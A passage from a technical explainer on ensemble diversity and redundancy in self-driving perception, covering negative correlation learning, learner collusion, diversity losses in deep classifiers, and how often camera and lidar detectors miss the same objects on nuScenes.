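Liu and Yao reached this formula by treating f̄ as a constant, although f̄ changes whenever fᵢ does. Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005), in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*, pointed out the mistake and found that it was harmless. The exact derivative multiplies the last term by 2(1 − 1/M), where M is the number of networks, so it only rescales λ. With two networks the factor is 1. Brown and colleagues also showed that the formula follows, up to a constant factor, from a single loss for the whole group:

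group loss = average squared error − λ × ambiguity

In each training step, the computer runs every network on the same example, calculates the average output, and adjusts each network's weights to move its output in the opposite direction to its derivative. The table shows one step for the estimates of 8 and 13 metres, assuming that each output moves by 0.1 times its derivative. In a real network, the movement also depends on how the weights affect the output.

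| λ | Derivative at 8 | Derivative at 13 | Estimates after the step | New average | New gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 3 | 8.2 and 12.7 | 10.45 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.75 | 1.75 | 8.075 and 12.825 | 10.45 | 4.75 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7.95 and 12.95 | 10.45 | 5 |

The average improves by the same amount in every row, but λ controls how fast the estimates approach each other. At λ = 0, the networks train independently, and each estimate moves towards the target. At λ = 1, both networks receive the error of the average, 0.5, as if they were two parts of one model. Since the average is too high, both estimates go down, including the one that was already too low.

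### How strong should the reward be?

If λ exceeds 1 in this simplified setting, the gap grows at every step without limit. Brown and colleagues proved a looser limit on λ for networks whose last layer is a weighted sum. On a single training example, the loss can have a minimum only if λ is below M/(M − 1), which is 2 for two networks and about 1.11 for ten. For the strength γ used with the exact derivative, the limit is M²/(2(M − 1)²). Their proof changes one weight at a time, so it doesn't cover the case in which two networks move apart together. In their experiments, λ = 1 was a useful practical limit in most cases.

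Below the limit, the best strength depends on how well the networks generalise. Imagine retraining the whole group many times, each time with fresh data and new starting weights, and recording the outputs for one input. The bias is the difference between the networks' typical output and the target. The variance measures how much each network's output changes from one retraining to the next, and the covariance measures whether the networks' outputs change together. Averaged over the retrainings, the squared error of the average output is:

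bias² + variance/M + (1 − 1/M) × covariance

Here the bias and variance are averaged over the networks, and the covariance is averaged over pairs of networks. For two unbiased networks that each have a variance of 4, the expected squared error of their average is 4 if the networks always move together, 2 if they move independently, and 0 if they always move in opposite directions. Networks in larger groups cannot all oppose each other this fully, because three networks cannot all be on opposite sides of the target. With M networks, the average covariance cannot fall below −variance/(M − 1).

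Raising λ gives more weight to the covariance, but the three quantities are not independent. Brown and colleagues showed that the variance contributes to both the ambiguity and the average individual error, so developers cannot maximise the ambiguity without affecting accuracy.

In tests on small networks using a pharmaceutical dataset, a group of 12 networks with six hidden units apiece had a mean squared error of 0.59 when trained with NCL and 0.77 when the networks were trained separately. The gains were greatest for large groups of very simple networks. As the strength of the NCL penalty increased, the error fell almost steadily until the weights began to grow without limit, and then it rose sharply. On Boston house prices, NCL did worse than training on bootstrap samples and worse than boosting, which trains networks in sequence to correct earlier errors.

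The reward for diversity also makes the group more flexible. Reeve and Brown (2018), in *Diversity and degrees of freedom in regression ensembles*, describe it as the inverse of regularisation, which restricts a model so that it does not fit noise. *Regularized negative correlation learning for neural network ensembles* makes the same point about λ = 1, where the group becomes one large unregularised model and tends to fit noise in its training data. Deep networks have this problem too. Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, found that training only the combined output gave worse results than training each network separately.

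### What changes for classification

A classifier outputs a probability for each class, and developers usually train it with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the correct class. The ambiguity decomposition above does not apply to this loss, because it requires squared error and a simple average.

*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) extends the squared-error decomposition to a broad family of losses. For each loss, it combines the networks' outputs into the value with the smallest average loss relative to them. The combined loss then equals the average loss minus a measure of spread that does not depend on the right answer. For squared error, the combination rule gives the ordinary average. For cross-entropy, it gives the normalised geometric mean, found by multiplying the M networks' probabilities for each class,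 taking the Mth root, and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

Suppose two networks give probabilities of 0.70 and 0.97 that a pedestrian is present. The table shows how far each combination rule's loss falls below the networks' average loss.

| Combination rule | Combined probability | Reduction if a pedestrian is present | Reduction if nobody is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 0.897 | 0.085 | 0.085 |
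| Ordinary average | 0.835 | 0.013 | 0.553 |

The benefit of diversity depends on the correct answer when the networks' outputs are combined with an ordinary average, so nobody can calculate it from the outputs alone. The geometric mean removes this dependence. Under either rule, the combined prediction is at least as good as the average network's. Wood and colleagues claim that the geometric mean gives a cleaner decomposition, not that it is more accurate.

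They also proved that when each answer counts only as right or wrong, as it does for redundant channels, no combination rule makes it possible to measure the benefit without labels.

Buschjäger, Pfahler and Morik (2020), in *Generalized Negative Correlation Learning for Deep Ensembling*, took a more practical approach by approximating the loss near the average output with a quadratic curve. The benefit of diversity then depends on how far each output is from the average and how sharply the loss curves at the average. The approximation is exact for squared error. For cross-entropy applied to raw class scores, the approximation error depends on a bounded third derivative, so it is small if the outputs are close together.

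Calculating this curvature is expensive for many classes, so Buschjäger and colleagues propose a simpler loss:

λ × loss of the combined output + (1 − λ) × average loss of the networks

At λ = 0 the networks train independently, and at λ = 1 they train as one model. For squared error, replacing the loss of the combined output with its ambiguity decomposition recovers the ordinary NCL group loss. The new formula also works for other losses without a separate measure of diversity, and several earlier training methods are special cases of it or closely related to it.

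*Deep Negative Correlation Classification* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2022) derives a decomposition for the ordinary average of probabilities. The decomposition subtracts the distance between each network and the average, but the training loss printed in the paper adds it, so minimizing that loss as written would pull the networks together. The classifiers also share every layer except the last, so they could not serve as redundant channels even if the sign were corrected.

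Wood and colleagues conclude that developers should not try to maximise diversity. The expected loss, averaged over many retrainings, equals unavoidable noise plus the average bias and average variance, minus the diversity. In one experiment with handwritten digits, networks with 20 hidden units were more diverse than networks with 100, but the larger networks had a lower combined loss because their bias and variance were lower.

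When networks share a design and training process, diversity among them can cancel variance but not bias, the error that remains no matter how many retrained networks are averaged. Networks with different designs can have different biases, which may partly cancel. This is a theoretical reason to mix architectures when their outputs are averaged.

### Cancelling errors and coincident errors

Suppose the two networks are the channels of a 1-out-of-2 system, and a distance estimate is good enough if it is within 1 metre of the truth. The average of 8 and 13 metres is good enough, since it is only half a metre too high. But the individual estimates are off by 2 and 3 metres, so both channels have failed at once, which is a coincident error.

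If the first network learned to give the correct distance, the 1-out-of-2 system would have a working channel, but the average would get worse.

| Estimates | Average squared error | Ambiguity | Squared error of the average | Channels within 1 metre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 13 | 6.5 | 6.25 | 0.25 | None |
| 10 and 13 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 | One |

The group loss in NCL is the average squared error minus λ times the ambiguity, so the two pairs have the same loss at λ = 0.5. When λ is higher, the pair in which both channels fail has the lower loss. At λ = 1, if the second network's output stays at 13 metres, the group loss is lowest when the first network outputs 7 metres, because the average is then exactly 10.

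This conflict disappears if both networks can learn the correct distance, because two correct estimates give the lowest possible loss for any λ up to 1. It arises on inputs that at least one network cannot get right, which are the inputs engineers add a second channel to handle.

NCL lowers the correlation between numerical errors, while ρ measures the correlation between failures. Using the word "correlation" for both can hide the conflict. Suppose the errors of each estimate are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres.

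| Correlation between numerical errors | Average is off by more than 1 metre | Both channels are off by more than 1 metre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| −1 | 0% | 4.6% |

An error correlation of −1 is ideal for the average but as bad as identical networks for the 1-out-of-2 system. Whenever one estimate is 2 metres too high, the other is 2 metres too low, so the channels always fail together and the correlation between their failures, ρ, is 1. Uncorrelated errors would be best for redundant channels here.

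Opposite errors can still be useful if only one direction is dangerous. A car that overestimates the distance brakes too late, while one that underestimates it brakes too early. If the car always acts on the shorter of two networks' estimates, negatively correlated errors protect it because the networks rarely overestimate together, but it brakes too early more often.

The conflict is also milder for yes-or-no questions. If a system averages two networks' probabilities that a pedestrian is present and brakes when the average is above 50%, the ensemble is wrong whenever both networks are wrong. The ensemble's error rate is therefore an upper limit on the rate of joint failures. This limit no longer holds with three or more classes. In the earlier cyclist example, averaging gave the right class although both networks' top answers were wrong.

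Majority voting can have the opposite problem. Wood and colleagues discuss "good" and "bad" diversity in votes between two classes. If two of three networks detect a real pedestrian, the third network's differing output is good diversity, because the majority overrides its mistake. If only one network detects the pedestrian, its differing output is bad diversity, because the majority overrides the right answer. A 1-out-of-3 system, in which the car brakes when any channel reports a pedestrian, would still brake in the second case, so it benefits from diversity that is bad for a majority vote.

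A loss for redundant channels would have to reward having one correct network, whatever the average is. Stochastic multiple choice learning, which Buschjäger and colleagues compare with their own method, comes closer to this. For each training example, it updates only the network with the smallest loss. With estimates of 8 and 13 metres, only the first network would learn, and its estimate would move towards the true value of 10. But if this continues, each network may handle only its own share of the inputs, leaving the system with no backup when the network that handles a given input fails.

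## Do diversity losses lower coincident errors in deep classifiers?

There is little evidence that diversity losses lower coincident errors in deep classifiers. Most studies of these losses report the accuracy of the networks' combined output and do not count the inputs on which every network is wrong. Strongly rewarding diversity usually lowers the combined accuracy of large classifiers, although small networks often benefit.

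Ensemble accuracy is a poor substitute for the joint failure rate. In an extreme example, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 language models on the same legal questions. A majority vote was wrong on 15.7% of them, compared with 9.5% for the best single model, but all 15 models were wrong together on only 1.6%. With a gap that wide between the vote's failure rate and the joint failure rate, a training method could improve either one and worsen the other.

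### Learner collusion

At λ = 1, the group loss in NCL is the loss of the combined output, which most people who build ensembles want to minimise. When Jeffares and colleagues trained ensembles jointly on ImageNet with this loss, all eight network designs they tried were less accurate than with separate training, by about 4 to 14 percentage points. For example, an ensemble of five ResNet-18 networks classified 68.1% of the images correctly after separate training and 62.7% after joint training.

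Jeffares and colleagues attribute this to what they call learner collusion. The networks' outputs shift in opposite directions, so the shifts cancel in the average but count as diversity. Suppose two networks have learned the same thing, and both estimate 10.2 metres for a pedestrian 10 metres away. If 3 metres is added to every output of one network and subtracted from every output of the other, their average is still 10.2 metres, but their estimates now differ by 6 metres.

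| | Before the shifts | After the shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 10.2 and 10.2 | 13.2 and 7.2 |
| Average squared error | 0.04 | 9.04 |
| Ambiguity | 0 | 9 |
| Group loss at λ = 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Group loss at λ = 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| Channels within 1 metre | Both | None |

The loss at λ = 1 is the same for both pairs, so training does not favor the first. The shifts make the networks appear much more diverse, although neither has learned anything new, and they cause a coincident error in two channels that previously worked.

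When λ is below 1, opposite shifts of c metres add (1 − λ)c² to the loss. At λ = 0.99, the 3-metre shifts add only 0.09, so the loss barely penalises them. Jeffares and colleagues also show that, for squared error, NCL is equivalent to training each network towards a target that moves to compensate for the ensemble's error. If the ensemble's average is 0.5 metres too high, the target moves down by α × 0.5 metres, where λ = 1 − 1/(1 + α)². The target is then 0.5 metres too low at λ = 0.75 (α = 1) and 4.5 metres too low at λ = 0.99 (α = 9).

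To check whether collusion happens, they trained ensembles of 5 to 20 small networks on four tabular datasets and raised λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Diversity on the test data stayed low for most values of λ, then rose steeply near 1, often far above the ensemble's squared error. Subtracting each network's constant shift, which leaves the average output unchanged, typically removed about half of the diversity at λ = 1. The rest may include shifts that vary from one input to the next, which this correction cannot remove.

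They also dropped 20%, 40% or 60% of the networks at random after training. This made little difference for most values of λ, but near λ = 1 the error rose sharply because the remaining shifts no longer cancelled. This is the most worrying result for redundant channels, which have to work without each other. However, the experiments measured the error of the average, not how often all the networks failed together. Collusion also does not always harm the average. On a dataset of Facebook posts, the ensemble's error hardly changed.

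Özdogan, Bronstein and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art*, dispute the explanation. They point out that opposite shifts that leave the joint loss unchanged must raise the average individual loss as much as they raise diversity, so the networks gain nothing from them. They also got joint training to work for a network that identifies speech sounds from magnetic recordings of brain activity, using up to 100 recordings for each prediction. Training the network on the average of its raw class scores gave a balanced accuracy of 64.1% across 39 sounds, compared with 11.3% when it was trained on single recordings and its probabilities were averaged afterwards. On imagined digits, joint training did worse, at 41.8% compared with 52.6% for averaging afterwards.

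Their arithmetic is right, as the two equal losses at λ = 1 in the table show. But the shifts can appear without lowering the loss, as long as the loss doesn't penalize them. Özdogan and colleagues also use one network for all the recordings, so it cannot give each member of the group its own constant shift. Their experiment shows that joint training can succeed, but it is weak evidence about separate networks. On either account, the extra diversity makes the individual networks perform worse, which is a bad tradeoff for a system that relies on each of them.

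### Why large networks respond differently from small ones

Collusion appears mainly near λ = 1, which leaves open whether a milder reward is safe. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) trained 574 ensembles, mostly of four networks each, with four diversity terms. One was the same as in the group loss above, with cross-entropy in place of squared error. The other three measured differences between the networks' predicted probabilities in other ways. The researchers varied the strength of each term widely, from a reward for diversity to a penalty on it.

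| Networks | Training | Ensembles | Effect on ensemble accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Diversity rewarded | 86 | 73% improved |
| Large | Diversity rewarded | 134 | 61% got worse, 29% showed no significant change |
| Small | Diversity penalised | 82 | 56% got worse, 40% showed no change, 4% improved |
| Large | Diversity penalised | 149 | 74% stayed about the same or improved |

The small networks were ResNet-8 and LeNet. The large ones included ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, which are modest by current standards. On ImageNet, ensembles of three ResNet-18 networks reached 71.5% accuracy without a diversity term, 71.1% with a reward equivalent to λ = 0.5, and 70.2% at λ = 0.9. A slight penalty gave 71.4%. Abe and colleagues did not repeat these ImageNet runs enough to show how much of the smaller differences is noise.

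Buschjäger and colleagues had found a similar pattern with 16 networks on CIFAR-100. For their weakest networks, whose weights could only be −1 or +1, the best λ was 0.9 or 1. For ordinary networks with 88,100 weights it was between 0.8 and 0.9, and for networks with 706,468 weights it was anywhere from 0 to 0.7.

Abe and colleagues attribute the difference to how many predictions are already correct and confident. Suppose two networks both give the correct class a probability of 99%. They can move apart to 98% and 100% without lowering their average probability, but no further, because a probability cannot exceed 100%. To differ by 40 percentage points, one has to fall to 60% or less, which lowers the average to 80% at best. If both had started at 50%, they could have moved to 30% and 70% without changing the average. Most predictions by large networks are already correct and confident,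 so making these networks differ lowers the average more.

A loss would avoid this problem if it increased diversity only on images that the networks would otherwise get wrong, but that would require knowing in advance which images those are. Abe and colleagues found that an ordinary ensemble had correctly classified most of the test images on which the rewarded ensembles were most diverse.

Two further results support the explanation. Large networks trained with squared error, whose outputs have no upper limit, could benefit from a reward for diversity. The reward also did less harm when training included label smoothing, which discourages very confident predictions. It is less clear why penalising diversity is harmless. Abe and colleagues suggest that the penalty reduces random variation between networks, much as making the networks larger does, but they did not test this.

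None of these experiments counted joint failures, but the same reasoning applies to them. Suppose two networks are both right on 930 of 1,000 images, only one is right on 40, and both are wrong on 30. The diversity term acts on all the images, but on the 930 that both networks get right, extra spread cannot remove a joint failure and can create one if both become less accurate. This may be why joint failures rose when Gottschalk and colleagues pushed their five networks hard to differ.

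Developers can also look for diversity among existing networks. Abe and colleagues assembled 1,050 mixed groups of four from a pool of CIFAR-10 networks and 427 from a pool of ImageNet networks. The score was again the loss of each group's combined output. Among groups whose members were equally good on average, mixed architectures did slightly better than retrained copies of one architecture. But the best groups overall consisted of the strongest networks, even though these made very similar predictions.

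### The case for diversity losses

Zhang and colleagues' deep negative correlation classification is among the more successful attempts. They compared eight classifiers trained with their diversity term against the same eight trained without it, using two sizes of ResNet.

| Network and dataset | Accuracy without the term | Accuracy with the term |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 94.85% | 95.05% |
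| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 78.42% | 79.05% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.51% | 76.82% |
| ResNet-101, CIFAR-10 | 95.36% | 95.53% |
| ResNet-101, CIFAR-100 | 78.48% | 78.82% |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 78.12% | 78.45% |

The gains are small but all in the same direction. They do not contradict Abe and colleagues, because Zhang and colleagues used a very weak diversity term. Its strength never exceeded 0.01 in these experiments, and 0.0001 worked best in a separate test with smaller networks.

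The gains are weak evidence about coincident errors, because Zhang and colleagues measured ensemble accuracy and the angles between the classifiers' weights. Each classifier receives a different eighth of the features from a shared network, so these angles compare weights that apply to unrelated features. Most of the individual classifiers were also weak, with accuracies between 60% and 90% on CIFAR-10, where the combined output reached about 94%. Eight separate ResNet-50 networks did better on CIFAR-100 than the eight classifiers with the shared network, at 80.26%.

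Abe and colleagues also surveyed 11 earlier methods that make networks differ on their training data. Seven were no more accurate than an ordinary ensemble, though several of those were faster. Two raised accuracy, one by less than 1% and the other by less than 2%. Another improved calibration, the match between a network's stated confidence and how often it is right. Better calibration could help a system decide which of two disagreeing channels to trust, but it does not help when both are wrong. The last method improved resistance to a particular attack. Some diversity losses, such as ADP, are designed for this separate goal. *Two is Better than One* (2025) describes how ADP rewards networks for spreading their probability over different wrong classes, so that an adversarial input (one altered to cause an error) affects them differently.

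*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) applies NCL to language models but trains them one after another, because joint training can collapse. A language model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, so models can differ in many trivial ways, such as in the probabilities of words that none of them would output. The method therefore uses only each model's most probable prediction to measure diversity. It still rewards disagreement with the ensemble, whether or not that disagreement corrects a shared error.

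*Enhancing Time Series Classification with Diversity-Driven Neural Network Ensembles* (2026) applies its loss to the networks' internal features instead of their outputs, to push different networks toward unrelated features. It describes this as effective for classifying time series, but the aim is again better ensemble performance. Two networks can use different features and still fail on the same input. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) notes that common ways of preventing overfitting, such as weight decay, may make networks more alike while improving each of them.

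### What a loss for joint failures would need

The clearest success comes from outside image classification. Krieg, Bezner and ten Brink (2026), in *Joint End-to-End Training of Weighted BP Decoder Ensembles*, trained ten decoders that recover a message from the same noisy radio signal. For each training signal, they updated only the decoder with the smallest loss, as in stochastic multiple choice learning. The share of messages the ensemble failed to recover fell from 0.81% to 0.28%. This share is an upper limit on the joint failure rate, because the ensemble always fails when all ten decoders do.

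The decoders' failures also overlapped much less. When at least one decoder in an average pair failed to recover a message, both failed 88.5% of the time before training and 31.5% of the time afterwards. Every decoder performed worse on its own after training. When Krieg and colleagues instead trained all ten decoders equally on every signal, the ensemble's error rate rose.

These gains are somewhat inflated because the ten decoders began as almost identical copies. The gain over a published ensemble of ten specialised decoders was smaller. The new ensemble reached an error rate of one in 10,000 at a signal-to-noise ratio 0.23 decibels lower. Each decoder had only 256 trainable weights, so the success fits the finding that small models benefit most from diversity.

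Unlike a car, a radio receiver can discard most wrong answers, because valid messages satisfy a set of parity checks. It then chooses the remaining candidate that best matches the signal, so it can use decoders that are each good at only some signals. When Buschjäger and colleagues tried the same training rule on CIFAR-100, they averaged the networks' outputs instead. With their weakest networks, the ensemble was right only about 5% of the time, less often than a single network. They did not report how often at least one of the 16 networks was right.

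A loss that counts only joint failures can be minimized by useless networks. If one network always reports a pedestrian and the other never does, exactly one of them is right on every image. The joint failure rate is zero and the error correlation is −1, but a car that brakes when either network reports a pedestrian would brake constantly. To prevent this, the loss would also have to keep each network accurate on its own, for example by including a weighted average of the individual losses.

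One simple candidate loss multiplies the networks' probabilities of being wrong. If network A gives the correct class a probability of p and network B gives it q, the loss is (1 − p)(1 − q). Raising p by 0.1 lowers this loss by 0.09 when q is 0.1, but by only 0.001 when q is 0.99. Network A would therefore learn mainly from the images that B gets wrong, whereas a general reward for diversity also acts on images that both networks already get right.

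But large networks make very few errors on their training images. Buschjäger and colleagues point out that if every network has zero training loss, the networks can have no diversity on the training data, and the loss does not encourage any. Suppose two networks each misclassify 50 of 50,000 training images, with 20 of those errors in common, and both misclassify the same 3% of new images. Then 50,000 new images would contain 1,500 joint failures, but the networks have only 20 to learn from in training. Several of those 20 images may be mislabeled, in which case correcting the "failure" would teach one of the networks a mistake.

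Holding back some of the images would reveal errors at a more realistic rate, but each network would have fewer images to learn from. Once the networks trained on the held-back images too, they would soon fit those as well. Krieg and colleagues avoided the problem by generating new signals for every update, 2.56 million in all. At the error rates they measured, every network in the ensemble would have been wrong on roughly 7,000 to 21,000 of those signals. A developer of driving systems would need a similar supply of new labelled scenes, from a fleet or a simulator, and more of them as the networks improved and joint failures became rarer.

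## How separately do cameras, lidars and radars fail?

If low sun washes out a pedestrian in a camera image, changing the network cannot restore the missing information, but a second channel with a different sensor may still have a usable signal. Different sensors also share weaknesses, though. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera detector and a lidar detector on the same scenes. The two detectors missed the same 31% of objects. If they had failed independently at the same individual rates, that overlap would have been 21%.

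### What each sensor measures

A camera records light from the scene. Its images have fine detail, colour and texture, so a network can read signs and tell a person from a post. But the images are flat, and the network has to estimate distance from clues such as apparent size. Glare, darkness and dirt on the lens spoil the images.

A lidar sends out laser pulses and measures distance by timing their reflections. A reflection that arrives after 200 billionths of a second comes from an object 30 metres away. Pulses in many directions produce a cloud of points with accurate positions but no colour. The pulses fan out, so an object twice as far away gets only about a quarter as many points. Dark or transparent surfaces may reflect too little light to produce any points.

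A radar does the same with radio waves, and it can also measure how fast an object is approaching or receding, because the object's movement shifts the frequency of the reflected wave. Radio waves pass through bad weather better than light does. But a car radar's beams are wide, so it locates objects less precisely, and irrelevant metal objects, such as a plate in the road, can confuse it.

Three conditions make objects harder to detect for all of these sensors.

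| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long distance | Fewer pixels and a rougher distance estimate | Fewer points | Weaker reflections, and neighbouring objects blur together |
| Small size | Few pixels | Few points | Often no reflection at all |
| Occlusion (another object in the way) | Only part of the object is visible | Pulses stop at the obstacle | Parked objects are especially hard to pick out |

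A van that blocks a camera's view of a child usually blocks the lidar and the radar too, because all three are mounted on the same car. Their different measuring principles give little protection against this.

### Separate channels and early fusion

Many self-driving systems process data from different sensors together. In early fusion, one network combines the data from all the sensors before it locates objects, so it can add up weak evidence. For example, three lidar points and a faint outline in the camera image might each be too little for a separate detector to find a cyclist, but together they may be enough.

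This can make early fusion more accurate. On nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings from Boston and Singapore, the lidar detector that Cao and colleagues used scored 65.5% mean average precision (mAP). Combining separate camera and lidar detections raised the score only to 66.7%, while four networks that merged the sensors' data internally scored between 67.3% and 72.1%.

The drawback of fusing the sensors in one network is that they no longer belong to separate channels. Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, thinks such a network would probably not cope with mud on the front camera, because its developers trained it to rely on all the sensors. Fusion networks do cope with some missing sensor data. *TransCAR* (2023), which adds radar to a camera detector, detected more pedestrians than the camera detector alone, even though most pedestrians in nuScenes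 return no radar signal. But its training data included many pedestrians with no radar signal, and training data may not include many images from a muddy camera.

A car can combine the two designs. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which can drive a car under limited conditions. Its main channel fuses data from all the sensors. Separate checks, each based on one sensor channel, test whether the car is violating a safety constraint. If at least two checks find a violation, the car switches to a safe fallback path. This prevents one sensor's false alarm from triggering the fallback, but it also means the fallback isn't triggered when only one sensor detects a real obstacle.

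### Mobileye's argument for separate channels

Mobileye's *True Redundancy* argues for keeping cameras separate from radar and lidar. The company, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, built one test car that drives with cameras alone and another that drives with radar and lidar alone. It then combines both systems in one vehicle. Each channel must detect everything that matters and build its own model of the surroundings.

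Mobileye states in its description of its safety methodology that, if the two channels fail independently, the probability that both miss a critical object is the product of their individual probabilities of missing it. The company expects this to cut the data needed for validation from hundreds of millions of hours to tens of thousands. Weast, who worked for Intel when it owned Mobileye, calculates that two independent channels that each fail once in 10,000 hours would fail together once in 100 million hours.

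The argument goes back to Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, who considered three subsystems instead of two. They do not require complete independence. By their definition, two subsystems' errors are approximately independent if, for some constant c:

P(both fail) ≤ c × P(first fails) × P(second fails)

At c = 1, the subsystems fail together no more often than independent ones would. The definition sets only an upper limit because failing together less often does no harm.

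In their design, each subsystem judges whether the situation is dangerous, and the majority decides. The system misses a danger only if at least two of the three subsystems miss it. If each subsystem misses a danger with probability at most p, both subsystems in any pair miss it with probability at most cp². There are three pairs, so the system misses it with probability at most 3cp². The same limit applies to ghosts, which are reported dangers that do not exist, so the probability of either error is at most 6cp².

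If the target is one dangerous error in a billion hours and c = 1, each subsystem may miss a danger about once in 77,000 hours and report a ghost equally often. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that testing each subsystem separately takes on the order of 100,000 hours of data instead of a billion.

Any two subsystems satisfy the definition if c is large enough, so the value of c matters. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give no measured value, but they argue from the physics of the sensors that c should be small. Bad weather affects cameras but not radars, while stray metal affects radars but not cameras. Cameras and lidars both have trouble in fog, but the researchers expect them to make different kinds of error, with the camera missing objects and the lidar reporting objects that aren't there.

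The conditions in these examples all affect the sensors differently. But a distant, half-hidden child is harder for both a camera and a lidar to detect, and the likely error for both is a miss.

For two channels with the same failure rate p, the earlier formula for the joint failure rate gives c = 1 + ρ(1 − p)/p, so c is large when failures are rare. If each channel fails once in 77,000 hours, an error correlation of 0.01 makes c about 770, and the limit on the system's error rate is then about 770 times the target.

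With two channels instead of three subsystems, the miss rates can be multiplied only if the car accepts a report from either channel, and it then also accepts false detections from both. Weast considers false alarms merely uncomfortable as long as other drivers keep a safe distance, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider hard braking at high speed dangerous when a car is behind.

### How often both detectors miss

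Cao and colleagues made the kind of count that the argument lacks, though not for Mobileye's system. They ran the camera-only StreamPETR and the lidar-only TransFusion-L on 6,019 moments from the nuScenes validation recordings, then checked which of the two found each of the 187,544 labelled objects.

The comparison with independence in the next table is not theirs, but it follows directly from their counts.

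| Distance from the car | Camera detector missed | Lidar detector missed | Both would miss if independent | Both missed | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All distances | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% | 0.40 |
| Up to 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% | 0.51 |

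Adding the camera detector to the lidar detector reduces the share of missed objects from 39.8% to 31.2%, or by about a fifth. If the two detectors missed objects independently, the reduction would be almost half.

The correlation rises with distance. Many detectors trained on nuScenes are designed to cover only about 50 metres, which may partly explain the last row. But even within 10 metres, the lidar detector missed 28% of the objects that the camera detector missed, compared with 16% of all objects.

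In Mobileye's terms, c is only about 1.5 for all distances together (31.2% divided by 21.3%), but it could not have been higher than about 1.9, because the objects that both detectors miss cannot outnumber those that the lidar detector misses. From the nearest band to the farthest, c falls from 1.8 to 1.2 even though ρ rises from 0.16 to 0.51. A low c among detectors that miss half of the objects is therefore no evidence that c will be low when misses are rare.

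### Which objects both detectors miss

Distance explains only part of the overlap. As Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts, mixing near and far objects makes the detectors' misses somewhat correlated. A rough estimate from the counts is that both detectors would have missed about 23.6% of all objects if their misses had been independent within each of the four distance bands. That accounts for roughly a quarter of the gap between the 21.3% expected under full independence and the 31.2% observed. The rest must come from differences between objects at similar distances, such as their size and how much of each object is hidden.

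The type of object matters as well.

| Object | Camera detector missed | Lidar detector missed | Both missed | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 42.6% | 28.3% | 23.0% | 0.49 |
| Truck | 50.6% | 29.3% | 26.4% | 0.51 |
| Pedestrian | 57.9% | 50.8% | 37.1% | 0.31 |
| Bicycle | 64.5% | 60.2% | 46.0% | 0.31 |
| Traffic cone | 53.0% | 55.5% | 38.7% | 0.37 |

The sensors complement each other better on pedestrians than on cars, as measured by ρ, but the share of objects that both detectors miss is still larger for pedestrians because each detector is worse at finding them. Cones are the only object type here that the camera detector found more often than the lidar detector did. Cao and colleagues explain that small objects get few lidar points, while the camera still has enough resolution to show them, especially between 10 and 30 metres.

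Both detectors missed objects especially often when they were far away and had few lidar points. Both missed 82% of distant pedestrians with few points, and 91% of all objects more than 50 metres away with fewer than five points. Objects with few lidar points are often small, distant or hidden, which makes them hard for the camera to detect too.

The lidar detector also outperformed the camera detector by more behind the car (20 percentage points) than in front (7). Cao and colleagues suspect that the cause is the rear camera's wider lens, which spreads its pixels over a larger area. Two channels may therefore complement each other differently on different sides of the same car.

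In *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance*, Kuznietsov, Schweickard and Peters (2024) tested three camera detectors and three lidar detectors on the nuScenes validation recordings. They related each detector's missed pedestrians to facts about the pedestrian and the surroundings.

Distance and apparent size affected the camera detectors more than the lidar detectors. The lidar detectors were more sensitive to posture and speed, and were more likely to miss people who were standing, sitting or lying down than people who were moving. This may be because the number and strength of lidar reflections vary with a person's pose. Occlusion made pedestrians harder to find for all six detectors, but affected those that used cameras somewhat more.

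In Littlewood and Miller's model, the camera and lidar therefore have different difficulty functions, which is what developers want from forced diversity. A nearby person sitting on a kerb may be difficult mainly for the lidar, and a distant person walking mainly for the camera. But occlusion raises both functions at once, which increases their covariance.

Among the lidar detectors, PointPillars, an older design, responded to several factors differently from the other two, so a detector's weaknesses do not come from its sensor alone. Weather seemed to have little effect, but the recordings contained no fog or heavy rain.

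### Would better detectors fail more separately?

Cao and colleagues repeated their analysis with two weaker camera detectors, FCOS3D and BEVFormer, and the same lidar detector. They report how many pedestrians and cars only the camera detector found. Subtracting these counts from the lidar detector's total misses, which stay the same, gives the number of pedestrians and cars that both detectors missed.

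| Camera detector | Pedestrians missed by both | Lidar-missed pedestrians found by the camera | Cars missed by both | Lidar-missed cars found by the camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 44.4% | 13% | 25.7% | 9% |
| BEVFormer | 41.3% | 19% | 24.6% | 13% |
| StreamPETR | 37.1% | 27% | 23.0% | 19% |

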